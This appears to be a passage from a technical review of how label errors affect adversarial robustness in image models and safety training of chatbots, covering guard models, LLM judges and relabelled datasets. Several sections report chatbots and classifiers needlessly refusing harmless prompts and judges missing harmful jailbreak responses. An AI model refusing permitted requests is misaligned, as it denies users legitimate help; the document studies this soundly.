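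In *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019), Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues added 500,000 pseudo-labelled images to the 50,000 labelled images in CIFAR-10. The added images came from 80 Million Tiny Images, the web collection from which CIFAR-10 was drawn. Accuracy under their strongest attack was 62.5%, compared with 55.4% for TRADES without the extra images, and clean accuracy was 89.7%, compared with 84.9%. When they kept only 8,000 of the original labels, the model was still more robust than one trained on all 50,000 labelled images alone.

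They also compared pseudo-labels with true labels on SVHN, which comes with 531,000 extra labelled images. Robust accuracy was 75.3% without these images, 86.0% with pseudo-labels and 86.4% with true labels. Almost all of the gain therefore came from the images themselves. But extra images don't make a model robust without adversarial training. When Carmon and colleagues used ordinary training on the pseudo-labelled CIFAR-10 data, clean accuracy was 96.4% and robust accuracy was 0%.

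### Why a few wrong pseudo-labels do little harm

Uesato and colleagues also varied the share of wrong labels while keeping the CIFAR-10 images the same. In one test, they changed labels at random. Robust accuracy barely changed with up to 20% wrong labels and fell by less than 10 points with 50%.

In another test, the labels came from increasingly weak classifiers, whose mistakes follow a pattern. Robust accuracy barely changed as the share of wrong labels rose from 7% to 23%. At 48%, it was still 6.3 points higher than without the extra images. Ordinary training was much more sensitive to these mistakes, losing about 0.78 points of clean accuracy for each additional point of label error.

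Their explanation splits robust error as TRADES does, into ordinary mistakes and answers that change under attack. Mądry and colleagues' model had 87% clean accuracy and 46% robust accuracy, so ordinary mistakes accounted for 13 points of its robust error and changed answers for 41.

Adversarial training with a wrong pseudo-label can still teach a model not to change its answer when an image is slightly altered. Suppose the classifier labels a photograph of a cat as a dog. Training then teaches the model to give the same wrong answer, "dog", for the photograph and for every attacked version of it.

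Carmon and colleagues prove a similar result for a simplified problem with two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1. Each input is x = yμ + noise, where the vector μ separates the classes. The final classifier averages the inputs, each multiplied by its pseudo-label ŷ:

average of ŷx = (average of ŷy) × μ + average of (ŷ × noise)

The product ŷy is +1 for a correct pseudo-label and −1 for a wrong one, so if a share e of the labels is wrong, the product averages 1 − 2e. With 20% wrong labels, this factor is 0.6, and the average vector is shorter but still points along μ. A linear classifier depends only on the direction, and the noise shrinks as the number of inputs grows. The proof holds for a factor as low as 1/6, or about 42% wrong labels.

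More data can't correct a mistake that affects most examples of one kind. If the classifier labelled every kitten a dog, more photographs of kittens would only reinforce the error.

Images that belong to none of the classes can also lower accuracy. When Uesato and colleagues increased the number of web images from 200,000 to 500,000, accuracy fell from 53.35% to 48.99% under their strongest attack and from 85.85% to 78.34% on clean images. They blame the larger number of images that show none of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. Carmon and colleagues selected their images with a classifier that included an eleventh class for such images, which may be why 500,000 images helped them.

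### From found images to generated ones

Later work replaced web photographs with generated images. *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021) trained an image generator on CIFAR-10 and had an ordinary classifier label its output. This raised the best robust accuracy achieved without outside data from 57.14% to 66.10%, slightly above the 65.87% of the best model that used outside images.

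Some generators produce images without taking a class as input. *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Contrastive Guided Diffusion Process* (2022) uses one of these, so a separate classifier has to label the images. The choice of classifier seems to matter little. *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models* (2021) tried several classifiers that disagreed on up to 10% of the images, and the models trained on their labels differed only slightly.

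*Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021) gives three conditions under which generated data help. The classifier must be accurate enough, the generator must rarely produce images that happen to fool the classifier, and realistic images must be common enough.

One way to avoid doubtful labels is to keep only the images the classifier labels with high confidence. According to *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* (2023), Wang et al. (2023) kept the most confidently classified 20% of five million generated images. *Raising the Bar* chose images at random instead, because a confidence filter could bias the training set towards images that suit the classifier.

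In all these experiments, the model labels a clean image and the attacked version keeps that label. If the attack changes what the picture shows, the pseudo-label becomes as wrong as a human label would. Labelling the attacked image itself is harder, and GPT-4 was less accurate than people on the attacked photographs from Bartoldson and colleagues. *CAPTCHAs in the Agentic Era* (Salman and Bicakci, 2026) compared retraining on attacked images labelled by a vision-language model with retraining on true labels. Accuracy under attack was 65% with the model's labels and 71% with the true labels, although the difference disappeared over repeated rounds.

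### Three labels for one conversation

In the safety training of language models, a label can answer three different questions:

- Is the prompt harmful? Developers use this label to train guard models, which are classifiers that screen requests.
- Is the response harmful? This label trains guard models that screen a chatbot's answers.
- What should the model have done? This label trains the chatbot itself, often as a preference for one of two responses.

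If someone asks how to kill a frozen computer program and the chatbot refuses to answer, the prompt and response are both safe, but the chatbot should have helped. Labelling only the response would miss this mistake.

*GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard model that classifies prompt safety, response safety and refusal separately. If the model recognises a response as a refusal, it treats the response as safe. This is reasonable for a filter that looks for harmful text, but a chatbot trained on such labels would never learn that a refusal can be wrong.

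The right behaviour depends on how the labeller reads the prompt. In *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (Lyu and Rahmani, 2026), a language model answers fixed questions about the prompt and each response, and eight rules then turn the answers into one of five verdicts. From best to worst, these are helpful compliance (4), justified refusal (3), partial compliance (2), unjustified refusal (1) and harmful compliance (0).

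Take a chemistry question from someone who says they are studying the subject. One response refuses and the other gives substantive information. The rules produce these verdicts:

| How the labeller reads the prompt | Refusal | Substantive answer | Preferred response |
|---|---|---|---|
| It asks for a method or steps | Justified refusal (3) | Harmful compliance (0) | Refusal |
| It asks only for an explanation | Unjustified refusal (1) | Helpful compliance (4) | Substantive answer |

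The responses are the same in both rows. A single mistake about the prompt therefore reverses what the chatbot learns.

### What each kind of error teaches

If a harmful request is labelled safe, the model learns to comply with it. If a harmless request is labelled harmful, the model learns to refuse it needlessly. Suppose a training set has 300 harmful prompts and 700 safe ones, and the labeller gets 10% of the harmful prompts and 5% of the safe ones wrong:

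| True class | Labelled harmful | Labelled safe |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful (300) | 270 | 30 |
| Safe (700) | 35 | 665 |

Overall, 93.5% of the labels are correct. But about 11% of the prompts the model learns to refuse are harmless (35 of 305), and about 4% of those it learns to answer are harmful (30 of 695).

If the errors are scattered at random, most labels for each kind of prompt are still right, and the model may learn the correct rule. Clustered errors are more dangerous. Suppose 24 of the 30 missed prompts share one kind of disguise, which only 40 harmful prompts use. Then 60% of those 40 prompts are labelled safe. A classifier that matches the labels gives such prompts a 40% chance of being harmful and lets them through.

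The same can happen with needless refusals. If 20 of the 35 wrongly flagged prompts are among 30 harmless questions that contain an alarming word such as "kill", the classifier gives such questions a 67% chance of being harmful and blocks them.

An average over a whole test set can hide both problems. The classifiers' mistakes in Uesato and colleagues' experiment probably clustered too, but the researchers measured average accuracy over all the test images. Someone trying to misuse a chatbot can look for the one kind of request it handles badly.

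### People relabel WildGuardMix

WildGuardMix, a public dataset for training guard models, contains ordinary prompts and adversarial ones, which disguise the real request. In *Paved with True Intents*, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) asked people to relabel some of the WildGuardMix prompts.

The researchers first trained three small classifiers on a tenth of the training data. From the rest, they selected prompts to which these classifiers gave an average probability of harm between 35% and 65%. Six students read these prompts without seeing the original labels. For each prompt, the students wrote a sentence about what the user wanted and rated the prompt on a four-point scale from completely safe to completely harmful. The researchers reduced these ratings to "safe" or "harmful".

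The final dataset has 1,275 prompts. People disagreed with the original label on 27.5% of them, changing 15.2% from safe to harmful and 12.3% from harmful to safe.

Labels changed from safe to harmful more often for adversarial prompts (18.7%) than for ordinary ones (7.0%). The paper describes these figures as shares of the prompts originally marked safe, but they match the overall figure of 15.2% only if they are shares of all the prompts in each group. About 70.1% of the selected prompts were adversarial, and 0.701 × 18.7 + 0.299 × 7.0 = 15.2. The share of prompts originally marked safe that people judged harmful must therefore be higher than these figures.

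These rates don't apply to WildGuardMix as a whole, because the researchers selected borderline prompts. People also disagreed with each other, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.55, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If they used the two labels about equally often, they agreed with each other on roughly 78% of prompts, not much more than the 72.5% on which they agreed with the original labels. Many of the changed labels may therefore be on prompts with no clear answer.

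Ferrao and colleagues tested whether the new labels were more useful by training the same model on the same prompts with each set of labels. They measured F1, which combines the share of harmful prompts that a classifier catches with the share of its flags that are correct.

| Training labels | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| Original WildGuardMix labels | 0.800 |
| Human labels | 0.811 |
| Human labels and descriptions of intent | 0.822 |

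The human labels improved F1 by only 0.011, although they differed from the original labels on more than a quarter of the prompts. The gain could be due to chance, since ten training runs with different model-generated examples had a standard deviation of 0.010 in another experiment in the same paper.

The descriptions of what users wanted may be more valuable than the corrected labels. When Ferrao and colleagues trained a small model with reinforcement learning, a reward for describing the user's intent correctly raised its average F1 on five benchmarks from 0.818 to 0.836. GPT-5.4 scored 0.815 without extra training, and the best existing guard model scored 0.809.

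Another model, Gemma-3-27B, gave this reward by comparing each description with the human one. In a separate check, it agreed with an expert's decision to accept or reject a description 74% of the time, while a second person did so 80% of the time. This suggests that people could interpret a small number of difficult prompts and a model could apply their interpretations during training.

### How developers use models as labellers

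Some developers already have models do much of this labelling. Lyu and Rahmani mention three published methods, all from OpenAI: rule-based rewards (2024), deliberative alignment (2024) and safe-completion training (2025). In each, a prompted language model decides whether a response satisfies a written rule. OpenAI may do this differently today.

Guard models also learn from model-generated labels. Zaratiana and colleagues trained GLiGuard on WildGuardMix data and used GPT-4.1 to add labels for the type of harm and the type of attack. They warn that these added labels provide only weak supervision.

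The main evidence on how reliably models label examples comes from safety testing, where language models judge whether an attack on a chatbot has succeeded. A developer could use these judgements as training labels.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares such judges with people. The researchers attacked four open models and used a first judge, StrongREJECT, to flag harmful responses. People then rated 6,642 of the flagged responses from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and a rating of 3 or more counted as harmful. By this standard, only 1,437 of the responses (22%) were harmful, so StrongREJECT was wrong about most of them. (The paper gives the harmful share as 78%, but its counts show that it swapped the percentages for harmful and unharmful responses.)

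Four other judges then classified 2,746 responses, half of which people had labelled harmful. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. One judge was right 59% of the time and another only 51%. Changing the threshold for "harmful" did not solve the problem.

Combining judges did not solve the problem either, because they made many of the same mistakes. The judge with 59% accuracy was right on only 30% of the responses that all the others got wrong. Agreement between several models is therefore weak evidence that a label is correct.

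These results apply to difficult responses, because the first judge had already removed most plain refusals, which are easy to recognise. If 90% of all responses were plain refusals, a judge that recognised all of them and guessed on the rest would still be right 95% of the time. A judge can therefore agree closely with people overall and still be unreliable on the attacks that matter. The four judges are also older models, including one based on Llama 2, so newer ones may do better.

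### Newer judges disagree too

In *The Missing Compliance Class*, Bin Safi (2026) compared eight newer or larger models in the same role. Each model sorted the same two sets of 900 responses, each set from a different chatbot, into four classes: refusal, evasion, compliance and gibberish. The table gives the share of responses that some of these models classified as compliance, and an estimate based on human ratings of 99 responses from one set and 89 from the other.

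| Labeller | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 7.1% | 5.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.9% | 14.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 22.0% | 19.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 24.8% | 18.2% |
| People (estimate) | 27.1% | 28.2% |

On the second set, Llama-3.1-8B never used the label "compliance", yet it agreed with Gemini on 78% of the responses. Gemini classified 71.6% of them as refusals and only 14.2% as compliance. A labeller can therefore miss every harmful answer and still have a high agreement rate. Bin Safi recommends reporting how often a judge uses each label, which reveals this failure without human labels.

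The smaller models usually classified compliant answers as evasive. Bin Safi thinks they classified answers by style instead of content. Larger models and those that reason before answering did better, but most of them also labelled fewer answers as compliant than people did. The human estimate is rough because the samples were small.

Some of the disagreement is about definitions. If someone asks how to steal card data and the chatbot explains how to protect it, the response could count as a refusal or as evasion. When Bin Safi decided that such answers were evasive, the share of responses that Claude Opus 5 classed as refusals fell by 8.9 percentage points, but the share classed as compliance barely changed.

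In the two audits, StrongREJECT flagged many harmless responses, while the small models in Bin Safi's study missed most harmful ones. If these judgements were used as training labels, the false alarms would penalise acceptable answers and the misses would let harmful answers pass as acceptable. Neither study trained a chatbot on the judges' labels, so these effects are inferred.

### Same data, different labels

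Lyu and Rahmani trained a chatbot on two sets of model-made labels for the same 465 pairs of responses. In the older set, the labelling model read the prompt again for each response, so it could interpret it in two ways. In the newer set, it interpreted each prompt once and used that interpretation for both responses.

They used direct preference optimisation, which makes the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one. They then measured how often the chatbot refused 655 toxic prompts and 1,319 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones.

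| Chatbot | Refused harmless prompts | Refused toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 45.19% | 86.11% |
| Trained on the newer labels | 40.82% | 84.98% |

Training on the older labels made the chatbot refuse 2.99 percentage points more of the harmless prompts than training on the newer ones, with no detectable difference on toxic prompts. But the comparison was exploratory and used only five training runs for each set of labels. It also doesn't show that the newer labels were more accurate, only that they were consistent for each prompt.

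Missing labels may cluster in the same way as wrong ones. When Lyu and Rahmani tested their labelling model on 200 prompts that people had also labelled, it gave no usable answer for eight, all of them harmful prompts about self-harm. A dataset built this way could end up with too few examples of these important requests.

The comparisons by Lyu and Rahmani and by Ferrao and colleagues are direct evidence that changing the labels can change a language model's behaviour, though the effects were small. Neither team tested whether a chatbot becomes easier to misuse when its training labels miss one kind of disguised request. The clustered-error example gives a reason to expect that it would, but the example is only a calculation.

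Human labels are an imperfect standard for such comparisons. In *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026) examined Aegis 2.0, a safety dataset in which people labelled every prompt. They found 219 test examples whose prompts also appeared in the training data, and 34 of these (16%) had conflicting labels.

They then trained small classifiers on this dataset. Depending on the training method, the classifiers flagged 27% to 66% of harmless but harmful-looking prompts as unsafe. A larger model that was given only instructions, with no training on these labels, flagged 2% to 3%. On adversarial prompts, the trained classifiers were 8 to 23 points less accurate than the larger model.

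Alderete and colleagues suggest that duplicates may have contributed to the false alarms. The training data repeat 3,363 unsafe prompts, which brings the unsafe share to 59.1%, compared with 52.8% in the test data. A rough calculation suggests this effect is small. The difference multiplies the odds of "unsafe" by about 1.3, so a well-calibrated classifier would switch its label to "unsafe" only for prompts that it would otherwise give a 44% to 50% probability of being unsafe. The false alarms probably have other causes too, such as the small size of the classifiers or training data with too few harmless prompts that contain alarming words.
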